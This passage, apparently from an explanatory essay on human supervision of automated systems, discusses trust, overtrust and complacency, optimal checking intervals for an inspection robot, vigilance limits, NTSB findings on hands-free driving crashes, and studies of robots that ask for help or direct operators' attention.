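Players couldn't pause the game, so slower or clumsier play suggested that their attention was on the robot. Olsen and Goodrich had proposed measuring a user's free time the same way, by giving the user a second task, such as counting the bullfinches in the trees along the robot's route.

The explanation made no significant difference over the whole experiment. On the first two maps, people who had heard it tended to press more keys and lose fewer games, but this advantage disappeared by the third. The tests supported the overall pattern but did not establish a difference on any single map. People reacted to the robot's errors about as quickly with the explanation as without it, so any saving in attention had no visible drawback.

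Rosenthal and Carter argue that the game revealed changes in trust that their questionnaires missed. That may be true of the explanation, which had little effect on the ratings, but not of the robot's errors, since participants rated the robot as clearly less trustworthy, dependable and reliable after a run with an error. In the game, they pressed keys a little more slowly around the time of an error, but the fall in the number of presses wasn't statistically significant. The slower pace may have had nothing to do with trust, since they had to reach for the button to report the error.

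The game also measured the players' behaviour, whereas neglect time measures the robot's. Someone can leave a poor robot alone for an hour or a good one for a minute. How long people leave a machine alone is evidence of how much they trust it only if the machine's behaviour and everything else that affects their choice stay the same.

A supervisor who checks the inspection robot every 5 minutes may believe that failures are 16 times as frequent as they are. But a supervisor who estimated the failure rate accurately would choose the same interval if each minute of unnoticed failure did 16 times as much harm, or if each check took about four seconds instead of a minute. The logs would look the same in all three cases, though only the supervisor with the wrong belief would be checking too often.

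### Other reasons for looking

Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation, and note that large individual differences make its use hard to predict. Workload also affects monitoring, since a supervisor who isn't busy gives up little by checking a robot again.

An employer may also require a check every five minutes, and the interval then reflects the beliefs of whoever wrote the rule. Supervisors may also check more often than their employer would want if they expect blame for a flood but not for an unfinished report, because a missed failure is then worse for them than for the employer. This can happen even when they have an accurate idea of how often the robot fails.

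People also watch machines out of curiosity, especially new ones. Rosenthal and Carter cite earlier studies in which people tested a new robot's abilities or watched it instead of doing their own work. This kind of watching should decline once the novelty wears off.

The simplest way to tell whether distrust is responsible is to ask supervisors how often they think the machine fails and compare their answers with its record. Changes in the interval between checks can also help. A supervisor who checks much less on busy days was probably filling spare time. One who keeps the same interval on busy days and after months without a failure may be following a rule or avoiding blame. Evidence that the machine is reliable would do little to change either supervisor's habits.

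### What early checks teach

The strongest defence of frequent checking is that a supervisor has to learn how reliable a machine is. The square-root rule requires a failure rate, and nobody knows the rate for a new robot in a new building. A check that finds nothing wrong can still be useful if it helps the supervisor choose a better checking interval later.

If the robot turns out to be reliable, checking every 5 minutes takes about 54 minutes more over an eight-hour shift than checking every 20. That is a modest amount of time to spend guarding against the possibility that the robot fails every 50 minutes, in which case 5 minutes would be the right interval. At that failure rate, the supervisor would expect to find nine or ten failures in the shift, whereas at the robot's actual rate most shifts have none or one. A single day's checks should therefore be enough for the supervisor to abandon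 the more pessimistic belief and check less often.

Checking more often speeds up the estimate of a robot's failure rate less than one might expect. If the robot failed every 50 minutes, a supervisor checking every 20 minutes would find it stuck on about a third of his checks and would know by the end of the shift that something was badly wrong. When failures are rare, the estimate takes a long time because the supervisor has to wait for several of them, however often he checks.

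A supervisor learns more from early looks when they show how the robot works as well as whether it is stuck. The supervisor can learn which corridors give it trouble, whether it usually frees itself, and whether the status light can be trusted. That knowledge justifies waiting longer between later looks, or at least timing them better. This defence of early looks weakens once the supervisor stops learning anything new from them.

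People seem to adjust their trust with experience, though perhaps not by much. When the pump in Jieun Lee's plant worked accurately, average trust rose from 77.5 to 81.7 over four runs. Lee also summarises a driving study by Kraus and colleagues, in which trust kept rising while the automation worked without error and fell only briefly after the car asked the driver to take over. Muir and Moray, however, found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions. A supervisor may therefore have enough evidence to check less often but still not feel ready to do so.

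### A machine that nobody leaves alone

A supervisor who checks a robot every five minutes can still learn how long it can run without help if each check is only a look, because the robot keeps working and the supervisor can add up the time. But if the supervisor gives a new instruction every five minutes, no run lasts longer than that, and nobody finds out whether the robot would have lasted ten minutes or 800.

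When supervisors intervene too often because they distrust a system, the resulting record can seem to confirm their distrust. The two-robot teams in Crandall and Cummings's maze had short neglect times because people kept intervening, but someone who saw only the times might conclude that the robots needed constant direction. The supervisor may draw the same conclusion from memory, crediting every success to the last intervention.

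Operators learn even less about the automation when they take manual control. A person who steers a search robot doesn't find out where the planner would have sent it. The three operators in Jieun Lee's experiment who always ran the pump by hand had practised with the automatic mode during training, but they didn't use it again in the 36 runs that followed. They got more practice at manual control instead, and Jieun Lee cites research in which such practice increased operators' self-confidence. If that happened here, each run would have given them another reason to keep the automatic mode off, even if it would have done the job better.

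The supervisor can learn how long the machine works unattended only by leaving it alone for longer than feels comfortable, preferably on a job where a failure would do little harm. An inspection robot could start with a corridor of gauges that someone else also reads. If it gets stuck there, the supervisor loses a few readings but learns how long the robot ran without help.

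## Recognising overtrust and what it costs

A supervisor who overtrusts the inspection robot leaves it alone for too long. Suppose the supervisor believes it fails once in 12,800 minutes, a sixteenth as often as it does. The square-root rule then gives a checking interval of 80 minutes instead of 20.

| | Accurate belief | Failures believed a sixteenth as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking interval | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
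| Share of time spent looking | 5% | 1.25% |
| Average time a failure goes unnoticed | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Loss from unnoticed failures, per minute | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total cost per minute | 0.10 | 0.2125 |
| Looks for each failure found | 40 | 10 |

For each failure, the supervisor saves 30 minutes of looking but loses the equivalent of 120 minutes of work because the robot stays stuck for longer. The distrustful supervisor who checked every five minutes spent an extra 120 minutes looking to save the equivalent of 30 minutes of work, so the net loss is the same. The losses are equal only because the harm builds up at a steady rate. If the harm accelerates, as when a leak does more damage each minute than the last, checking four times too seldom is worse than checking four times too often.

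Complacency means checking a machine less often than is warranted by its failure rate and the harm a failure would do. An 80-minute interval between checks would be right if failures did much less harm or each check took much longer. A supervisor can also be complacent without overtrusting the robot. Someone with an accurate view of it may still check only every 80 minutes because another person would pay for the flood damage.

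*Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a 2012 conference paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones drew a similar distinction between people who don't perceive a risk and people who perceive it correctly but choose to tolerate it. Showing supervisors the robot's failure record might change the behaviour of the first group, but the second group already knows what the record shows.

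### Why the error is hard to notice

A supervisor who checks every 80 minutes finds the robot still working about nine times in ten, and more than half of all eight-hour shifts pass without a failure. Compared with checking every 20 minutes, this frees 18 minutes for other work on every shift. The extra loss from late discovery is larger, averaging 72 minutes a shift, but it occurs only on shifts when the robot fails.

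Even on those shifts, the supervisor may not realise how much time was lost, because they can see that the robot is stuck but not for how long, unless they also check the time of its last gauge reading. If they recorded those times, they would find that the time lost to late discovery was 16 times the time spent looking, when the two should be equal.

Counting the failures would also help. The supervisor expects to find the robot stuck on one look in 160, or once in five weeks, but finds it stuck on about one in ten, or about three times in a week of five shifts. Someone who keeps count should therefore lose this belief fairly quickly. Overtrust can last much longer when failures are rare. If a robot failed once in 80,000 minutes, its supervisor would work about 33 weeks between failures on average, so a few months without a failure would be very weak evidence that the robot was more reliable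 than that.

Each long gap between checks that passes without a failure seems to justify the next one. The same thing can happen without automation. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving track workers near Doncaster, England. They had walked back from their work site while trains were running, without incident, and assumed they could safely do it again after lunch, although the first walk had shown only that no train hit them that time. The team later agreed that complacency had played a part.

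### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all, using a simulated flight on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described the experiment on constant and variable reliability.

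In that experiment, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at the right level. They also had to supervise an automated system that monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. Usually the automation turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key before the gauge reset itself.

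The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should focus on steering and fuel. For one group, reliability stayed constant, with the automation catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to catch themselves.

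The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next 11, the people with variable automation caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up with the variable group.

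People whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures, and they don't seem to have done so by neglecting their other work, since they steered and managed fuel no worse. Having other work did affect detection, however. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

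The researchers had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves the same way. Automation with changing reliability should keep that view open to revision.

If people instead missed failures because they overtrusted the automation, believing it was better than it was, one might expect more misses with the more reliable version, which gave them fewer reminders that it could fail. But the two halves of the constant group did not differ significantly, even though the automation missed seven malfunctions per block for one half and only two for the other. This result, which the 1992 report called somewhat surprising, may mean that unchanging behaviour matters more than high reliability, but the halves were so small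 that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

Innes-Jones concluded from later research that complacency is most likely when people think automation is highly reliable and have many other demands on them. The 1993 experiments support the claim about other demands better than the claim about high reliability. She also found that there was little agreement on what complacency was or how it developed, and that much of the research had relied on how well people monitored a machine.

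### A missed failure is not a missed look

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Even someone who checks a system on the best possible schedule will miss some failures, so a miss doesn't show that they checked too rarely. To establish complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should have checked, then show that they checked less often than that.

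Suppose instead that the inspection robot's stoppages clear by themselves after ten minutes. A supervisor who looks every 20 minutes will miss half of them. However, only one look in 80 now finds the robot stopped, and finding it saves an average of five minutes of stoppage, worth 20 minutes of the supervisor's work. Each look is therefore worth a quarter of a minute on average but takes a whole minute. The best schedule is never to look, even though the supervisor then misses every failure.

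Faults in the flight simulation also cleared by themselves after ten seconds, so a person could miss one while properly attending to the joystick. A person could also look at the right gauge and not notice that it was wrong. Similarly, students in the repeat of Senders's dial experiment could look often and still miss a crossing.

Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when the system's design may be at fault. Accident statistics can have the same problem. Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005 that Britain's rail accident investigators reviewed, but warns that this may have been a convenient label. An investigator already knows that the skipped check would have revealed the danger, but the people who skipped it had to decide without knowing that.

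### Comparing people with an optimal schedule

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They had already repeated the flight experiment with 24 new participants and an eye tracker, and now compared those participants' eye movements with a calculated optimum. They had no eye-movement data from the 1993 experiments to test.

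Let x, y and z be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look lasts one second and that a person can look at only one display at a time. They then looked for the rates that minimise

C(x, y, z) = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

The three costs measure the share of automation failures missed and the shares of time that the aircraft is off target and the fuel is outside its limits. Each cost is 1 if the person never looks at the corresponding display and 0 if they never look away from it. To estimate the values in between, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one display at fixed intervals, timed by a metronome, and recorded how well they did.

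The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same for the more reliable and the less reliable automation. A person who followed them would catch almost every malfunction, so the few failures that optimal sampling misses can't by themselves explain poor detection in this task. Bagheri and Jamieson questioned whether there was any reason to automate the task.

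People whose automation stayed at the higher level of reliability detected fewer failures than any other group. They also looked at the gauges significantly less, and significantly less efficiently than was optimal for that task. These results support complacency, but the group's efficiency declined only over the first three blocks and then improved. By the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups.

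Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this counts against complacency, which is supposed to grow with long exposure to reliable automation. That is a reasonable objection to this account of how complacency develops, although the overall change across blocks fell just short of statistical significance. It doesn't rule out early complacency, because someone who looks too rarely at first and later corrects the mistake has still been complacent for a time.

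Their detection rate stayed significantly below that of the other groups even after their looking had improved, so looking too rarely can't fully explain the gap. They may have looked at the wrong moments, or seen an abnormal gauge without recognising it, but the averages don't show which.

The optimum is also open to question. Bagheri and Jamieson measured the share of failures missed, so missing both failures in a block with two counted as much as missing all seven in a block with seven. This is why reliability made almost no difference to the best strategy. They chose this measure because the instructions had made the three tasks equally important. If each missed failure had instead carried a fixed penalty, people with two failures per block would have had less reason to look than people with seven. Some of the apparent complacency could then have been a sensible use of attention.

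In the model, people also look at regular intervals and never turn away to use the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treated the optimum as a reference point that no one could reach. Most participants departed from it, including many with less reliable automation, largely because they looked at the steering too rarely and the fuel too often. An overall monitoring strategy can be inefficient for reasons unrelated to trust in the automated task.

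The group that looked least may have done so for another reason. Finding a failure rewards a person for looking. At one look every 4.3 seconds, a person makes about 140 looks in a ten-minute block, which is about 70 looks per failure with the more reliable automation and 20 with the less reliable version. People may stop looking because they so rarely find anything, even if they know that the automation can fail.

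Both experiments provide evidence that people can become poor at catching failures when automation behaves consistently and they have other work to do. Constant automation at the lower level of reliability went with poor detection in the original experiment, but less so in the replication. The eye movements are good evidence that some people looked too seldom at first, at least judged by the share of failures caught. The evidence that overtrust caused this is weaker, since competing work or a lack of reward could have had the same effect.

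### Limits of sustained attention

A person who watches a display for rare events tends to miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It can affect someone who expects the machine to fail and is trying hard to notice when it does, so it isn't evidence of overtrust.

Studies cited by Grier and colleagues (2003) found that people doing tedious monitoring tasks report a high mental workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. A supervisor who looks idle in front of a quiet screen may therefore be working hard. These findings complicate researchers' earlier explanation that the vigilance decrement results mainly from having too little to do.

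*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding work. In one line of research on lifeguards, the decline began after as little as five minutes. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers affected the size of the decline, but none eliminated it. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can reduce the decline substantially but not eliminate it, and motivation has a modest effect.

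Sharpe and colleagues suggest that these limits may be biological, though they accept that the evidence doesn't settle the question. They also acknowledge research in which experienced operators partly compensated by using their knowledge of the situation. So although the decline is common, the 5 to 15 minutes shouldn't serve as a universal safe limit. The review often found very large effects, which Sharpe and colleagues take to mean that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. That may go too far, because the measure they cite, partial eta squared, leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other sources, which can include lasting differences between people.

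The flight experiments help distinguish complacency from flagging attention. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but missed them when they had other tasks as well. Competition from those tasks therefore explains the results better than flagging attention does, although this doesn't mean the same people could have kept watching all day.

Supervisors can look for similar differences in their own work. Someone who overtrusts a machine leaves long gaps between checks, whereas someone whose attention is failing may keep checking but notice less. Rest should help with failing attention but do little for overtrust. Seeing the machine's failure record should make an overtrusting supervisor check more often, but it won't improve concentration. Many supervisors have both problems, so improvement after a rest doesn't prove that their trust was accurate.

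The supervisor of one inspection robot looks at it for one minute in every 20, so there is little reason to worry about sustained attention. A supervisor of 16 robots spends 48 minutes of every hour looking at them, which is almost continuous monitoring, and finds nothing wrong in 39 looks out of 40. The fan-out calculation assumed that the quality of these looks would not decline over the shift.

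Sharpe and colleagues suggest that when several people monitor the same AI-supported system, each may assume that a colleague or the system itself will catch a failure. A supervisor could therefore judge the system accurately but rely too much on the other people watching it. This concern is plausible, but Sharpe and colleagues say there is very little research on it.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

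Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and respond to hazards. Some versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The supervisor of an inspection robot can choose how long to go between checks, but the driver is supposed to watch continuously. The car may need no help for an hour and then need it within seconds. At 70 mph it travels about 31 metres a second, so a driver who looks down for five seconds covers more than 150 metres.

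NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* examines two crashes in 2024, both involving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system. On 24 February, at about 9:50 p.m. according to Newsday, one of these cars hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers.

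Vehicle data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the automation just before either impact, according to an NTSB account in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*. In San Antonio, a witness told NTSB investigators that she had changed lanes to avoid the stopped Honda and then saw the crash in her rear-view mirror. So at least one driver who was watching the road saw the obstacle in time to avoid it.

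The NTSB published its conclusions in 2026. It found that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because they were distracted, probably by the car's navigation system, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation, Collision Repair Mag reported. In Philadelphia, it found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a mobile phone. It attributed this distraction to overreliance as well. The driver was also going about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone, which Ford's system allowed.

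The San Antonio crash is the clearer case of overreliance, since alcohol and speeding could have caused the Philadelphia crash without any automation. But the San Antonio evidence covers what the driver did and doesn't establish what the driver believed. Overtrust would explain the behaviour, but so would ordinary distraction. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and a driver can look away from the road without believing that the car will stop for every obstacle.

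Crash investigations start from crashes, so they can't show how often drivers look away and arrive safely. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much risk a glance at the screen adds. Drivers also learn from safe trips what they can get away with, and they may have no failure to warn them before a fatal one.

The car's design also affected this evidence. The NTSB found that Ford's driver-monitoring system did not effectively prevent visual distraction and disengagement, and it recommended better monitoring. A driver who expects a warning from the car has a reason to look away, as in the simulator experiment by Petersen and colleagues. That is reasonable if the warnings are dependable, but dangerous if the car won't give them.

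An earlier crash shows why a single measure of behaviour can mislead. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, describe a fatal collision in 2016 in which the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the preceding 37 minutes. They regard this as a sign of overtrust, but a driver can watch the road without holding the wheel. With a system such as BlueCruise, which permits hands-free driving, the same figure would be almost no help in judging whether the driver was supervising the car.

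Liu and Hiraoka define overtrust more narrowly than Lee and See do, as a driver trusting the car in a situation it can't handle. Overtrust is hard to detect at the time because the driver may not know the car's limits and the car can't measure the driver's trust. They suggest that a person looking back on a trip, or a system that monitors both the driver and the automation, could compare the driver's trust with the car's limits.

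Specific questions would reveal some of the mistakes they describe. A driver may confuse adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed for convenience, with automatic emergency braking, which is meant to prevent a crash. Asking whether the car will stop for a stationary vehicle would detect this confusion better than asking how much the driver trusts the car. The answer may also explain why a driver who gives the car a modest trust rating still looks away.

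Drivers' trust ratings don't always match their behaviour. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports such a mismatch in a driving simulator. To identify overtrust, an investigator therefore needs to know both where the driver was looking and what the driver expected the car to do. A driver who knew that the car might not stop and looked down anyway was supervising too little, but not because of overtrust.

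## Helping supervisors look at the right machine at the right time

A remedy has to address the cause of the supervision problem. More information about a car won't help a driver who already knows that it may not stop and looks away anyway. For the inspection robot, the cause could be the number of silent failures, the time it takes to check the robot, or the supervisor's estimate of how often it fails. With several robots, it could also be the order in which the supervisor attends to them.

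### Machines that ask for help

Suppose the inspection robot detects 75% of its own failures and alerts the supervisor at once. Silent failures then happen once in 3,200 minutes instead of once in 800, and the best checking interval under the square-root rule doubles from 20 minutes to 40. Looking takes 0.025 minutes per minute and late discovery adds another 0.025, so the total halves from 0.10 to 0.05. The supervisor must also answer the real alerts, but they come only once in about 1,070 minutes.

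A supervisor who keeps checking every 20 minutes still gets most of the benefit, with a total cost of 0.0625. It is dangerous to treat silence as proof that the robot is working and stop checking, because a quarter of the failures never produce an alert.

False alarms can cancel the gain. A false alarm every 20 minutes that takes a minute to handle adds 0.05 and brings the total back to 0.10. At that rate there are about 53 false alarms for every real one, and many supervisors would have stopped answering long before then, which makes a failure that raises an alert no better than a silent one.

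This calculation assumes that the supervisor spends the minute dismissing the alarm and learns nothing else from it. If the supervisor instead fully checked the robot at each false alarm and made no other checks, and the alarms came at random times, the total would be about 0.075 and half of the gain would remain.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of alert on 20 people, most of them novices. Each person supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels it had given to objects. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, alerts came from a policy, trained on 134 simulated runs, that took into account whether the robot was likely to make progress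 alone and whether a person was likely to help.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy did significantly better than either alternative on area explored and workload. Trust did not differ significantly, and the fixed rule had the highest average, so judging the alerts by trust alone would have missed the improvement.

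The unsuccessful alerts weren't all false alarms, since a participant could also have ignored a good alert or sent the robot the wrong way. A robot that made progress after an intervention might have recovered by itself, so the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without a simulated operator's help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

Jiang and colleagues don't report two numbers that are important for supervising the inspection robot: how often people looked at it between alerts, and how many failures produced no alert. Participants said the alerts saved them from monitoring it continuously, especially when they were focused on the labelling task.

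People can be poor judges of whether their help will be useful, which is a good reason for the robot to estimate it. In the tunnel experiment described earlier, Jiang and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 19 of the 27 participants. Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 on average), and both groups were significantly more confident than the intermediate group (4.2). Yet the novices were the only group that didn't improve on the robot's own performance.

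### Requests for help and the supervisor's other work

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) begins with the example of someone picking fruit in an orchard beside a robot that needs occasional supervision. The experiment used a simulated robot that took items from grocery shelves. The supervisor's second task was to keep a mouse cursor on a moving ball.

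Eleven students did 60 trials each. The robot succeeded in 96% of its attempts at easy items and 75% of its attempts at hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. It asked for help at random, with a probability of 10% for easy items and 30% for hard ones. The supervisor could also interrupt an attempt and collect the item with a joystick.

Students rated their trust after each trial on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.4 after a success, 7.0 after a request for help, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after the student interrupted the robot. Trust was therefore higher after a request for help than after a failure.

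Mangalindan and Srivastava go further and suggest that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In their fitted equation, asking for help with a hard item raises trust only if it starts below 6.5. A person's trust on the next trial is 92% of their current trust, plus 0.52 if the robot asked for help with a hard item. Trust of 5 would therefore rise to 5.12, while trust of 7 would slip to 6.96. By comparison, a failure on a hard item would lower trust from 7 to about 6.0.

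The students also tended to track the ball slightly better when the robot asked for help. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest this is because the robot stood still until someone took over, so students could finish tracking first. In the fitted model, tracking was only about two percentage points better in three of four comparisons, and it was worse in the fourth.

The researchers then used their model to decide when the robot should ask. It never asked about easy items. It asked about hard ones if the supervisor's estimated trust was low or if they were tracking the ball badly, which suggested that they were already watching the robot.

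The scoring system helps explain this policy. A success earned three points and a failure lost four, so letting the robot attempt a hard item was worth 1.25 points on average. Asking for help earned one point and an interruption earned none. Leaving aside the tracking score, asking was the better choice once the chance of an interruption passed 20%. The robot therefore asked distrustful supervisors for help with items it was just as likely to collect as before. This avoids interruptions but gives those supervisors fewer chances to see the robot succeed.

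Five more people tried a robot that used this policy and one that never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 without it, and the total number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Five people are too few to establish the benefit. The comparison also can't show that estimating trust was necessary, since a robot that asked about every hard item might have done as well.

The second task may itself have reduced interruptions. Students interrupted at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment without the ball. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) describe that simpler task in more detail in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* and also report better results when the robot took trust into account. The two experiments had different participants, so the fall in interruptions is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that busy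 people leave a machine alone without necessarily trusting it more.

### Making each look quicker

Shortening each look can help as much as reducing silent failures. If a better display let the supervisor check the inspection robot in 15 seconds instead of a minute, the total loss would also halve. The best interval between looks would be shorter, though, because each look would take less time.

| Change to the inspection robot | Best interval | Total cost per minute |
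|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 0.10 |
| Reports 75% of its failures | 40 minutes | 0.05 |
| Reports 75%, with a false alarm every 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.10 |
| A look takes 15 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.05 |
| Reports 75%, and a look takes 15 seconds | 20 minutes | 0.025 |

An organisation that installs a better display should therefore expect supervisors to check the machines more often. If it mistook the extra checks for distrust and discouraged them, it would lose part of the display's benefit.

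Designers have little evidence about how a robot's behaviour can draw or release a supervisor's attention, according to *Attune* (2026). The Attune tool records where operators look while they watch several robots, then plays the recording back so they can explain what drew each look. The recordings could show which movements draw attention unnecessarily. Gaze patterns varied between people in the user study, so a single layout may not suit everyone.

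### Computing where attention should go

When one person supervises several robots, software can try to work out which robot needs attention next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, using a task in which robots fetched objects from a maze before time ran out. In a first study of 16 people, teams of eight robots did worse than teams of six, partly because people sent more robots into the maze than they could get out again. People could have left two of the eight robots idle, but only three of them used fewer than eight.

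The researchers used records of these sessions to build a simulation with four parts:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator attends to it
- how its situation changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses

They kept the first three parts as observed and looked for a better version of the fourth. Each candidate strategy set an order of priority for every minute of the mission, for example putting robots that needed a new route ahead of robots without a goal. With 24 possible orders for each of eight minutes, there were about 110 billion strategies. A genetic algorithm searched them by repeatedly combining and altering the more successful ones.

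The best strategy found gave low priority to sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes. It also put less emphasis on changing routes mid-mission, when operators could help more by doing jobs the robots couldn't do alone. The simulation predicted that this strategy would raise the score (objects collected minus robots lost) by nearly three points.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode they chose which robot to look at. In guided mode the screen highlighted the robots that the strategy favoured, and in automatic mode they clicked "Next" and the software chose the robot. Scores did not differ significantly between modes, though the average was lowest in automatic mode, where participants followed the computed strategy most closely.

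The simulation was based on the false assumption that changing who chose the robot would leave everything else the same. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode. The researchers think this was partly because people had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. When the simulation included the longer times, its predictions matched the results.

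An even smaller change had upset the predictions earlier, when a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive. People had to find a city on a map to pick up an object, and this cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15. Scores were well above the forecast until the researchers corrected for the change. An organisation that computed a schedule for its supervisors would have to measure again after almost any change to the equipment.

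People chose a recommended robot only about 60% of the time in guided mode, compared with 50% when they couldn't see the recommendations. Three quarters of them felt the recommendations were not ideal or important. Still, eight of the 12 liked guided mode best, and several said it had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight liked automatic mode least, although it lowered their reported workload.

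Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Participants' preferences support that conclusion better than their scores do, since scores in guided mode were not significantly better than when participants chose for themselves. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### Showing one alarm at a time

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether software can direct people's attention without making them less efficient. In their first experiment, 30 people each supervised six simulated robots that searched a building for victims. In one condition, people had no alarms and had to spot failed robots on the map or in the camera views. In another, a panel showed every robot's status. In a third, the panel showed one failure at a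 time, in order of arrival, and hid the rest until the person had dealt with it.

Only the full panel led to significantly faster detection than no alarms, even though all the failures were equally hard to repair and the order in which people repaired them shouldn't have mattered. The cumulative delay was 933 seconds with the full panel, 1,120 with one alarm at a time and 1,210 with no alarms. People with the full panel were also quicker than the other groups to select a robot whose camera showed a victim. These faster responses didn't change the number of victims they found.

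The second experiment, with 30 people and eight robots, included failures that took different lengths of time to repair. A single-alarm display could therefore show the shortest job first, and the researchers expected it to beat the full panel.

| | Full panel | Shortest job first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
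| Locations marked wrongly | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Showing the shortest job first brought no advantage in repairs over letting people choose. It did better than order of arrival by 1.3 failures, a difference of borderline statistical significance. That gain is far smaller than those in Mau and Dolan's simulations, which assumed that the supervisor would lose nothing by following the computed order.

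Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. People who can't choose the next robot may take longer to switch to it and may lose track of the wider situation, especially if the robot is in a distant part of the building. Alternatively, the imposed order may conflict with their plans, so they stop using the aid. The extra 1.6 seconds in Crandall and colleagues' automatic mode fits the first explanation.

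The evidence for a loss of awareness is mixed, however. In the second experiment, people with the full panel were the fastest to mark a victim after selecting a robot, as the explanation predicts. In the first experiment, people with the full panel were the slowest, averaging 17.6 seconds, compared with 16 for those shown one alarm at a time and 14.9 for those shown no alarms.

The full panel also had drawbacks. Its users missed the most victims, although finding victims was their main task, and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to repair left users less attention for the cameras. A supervisor whose own work matters more than the robots' downtime might reasonably prefer one alarm at a time.

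The best order can also depend on everything in the queue. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in a mathematical model that no policy is optimal if it assesses each waiting task separately, because answering one delays the others.

### Displays of confidence and reliability

A supervisor who thinks that failures are 16 times as frequent as they are, or a sixteenth as frequent, has a total cost of 0.2125 per minute instead of 0.10. A display that corrected either belief would reduce the total cost by more than a robot that reported 75% of its failures, but it would not reduce it at all for a supervisor whose belief was already accurate. The display's value therefore depends on whether it moves the particular supervisor's checking interval in the right direction.

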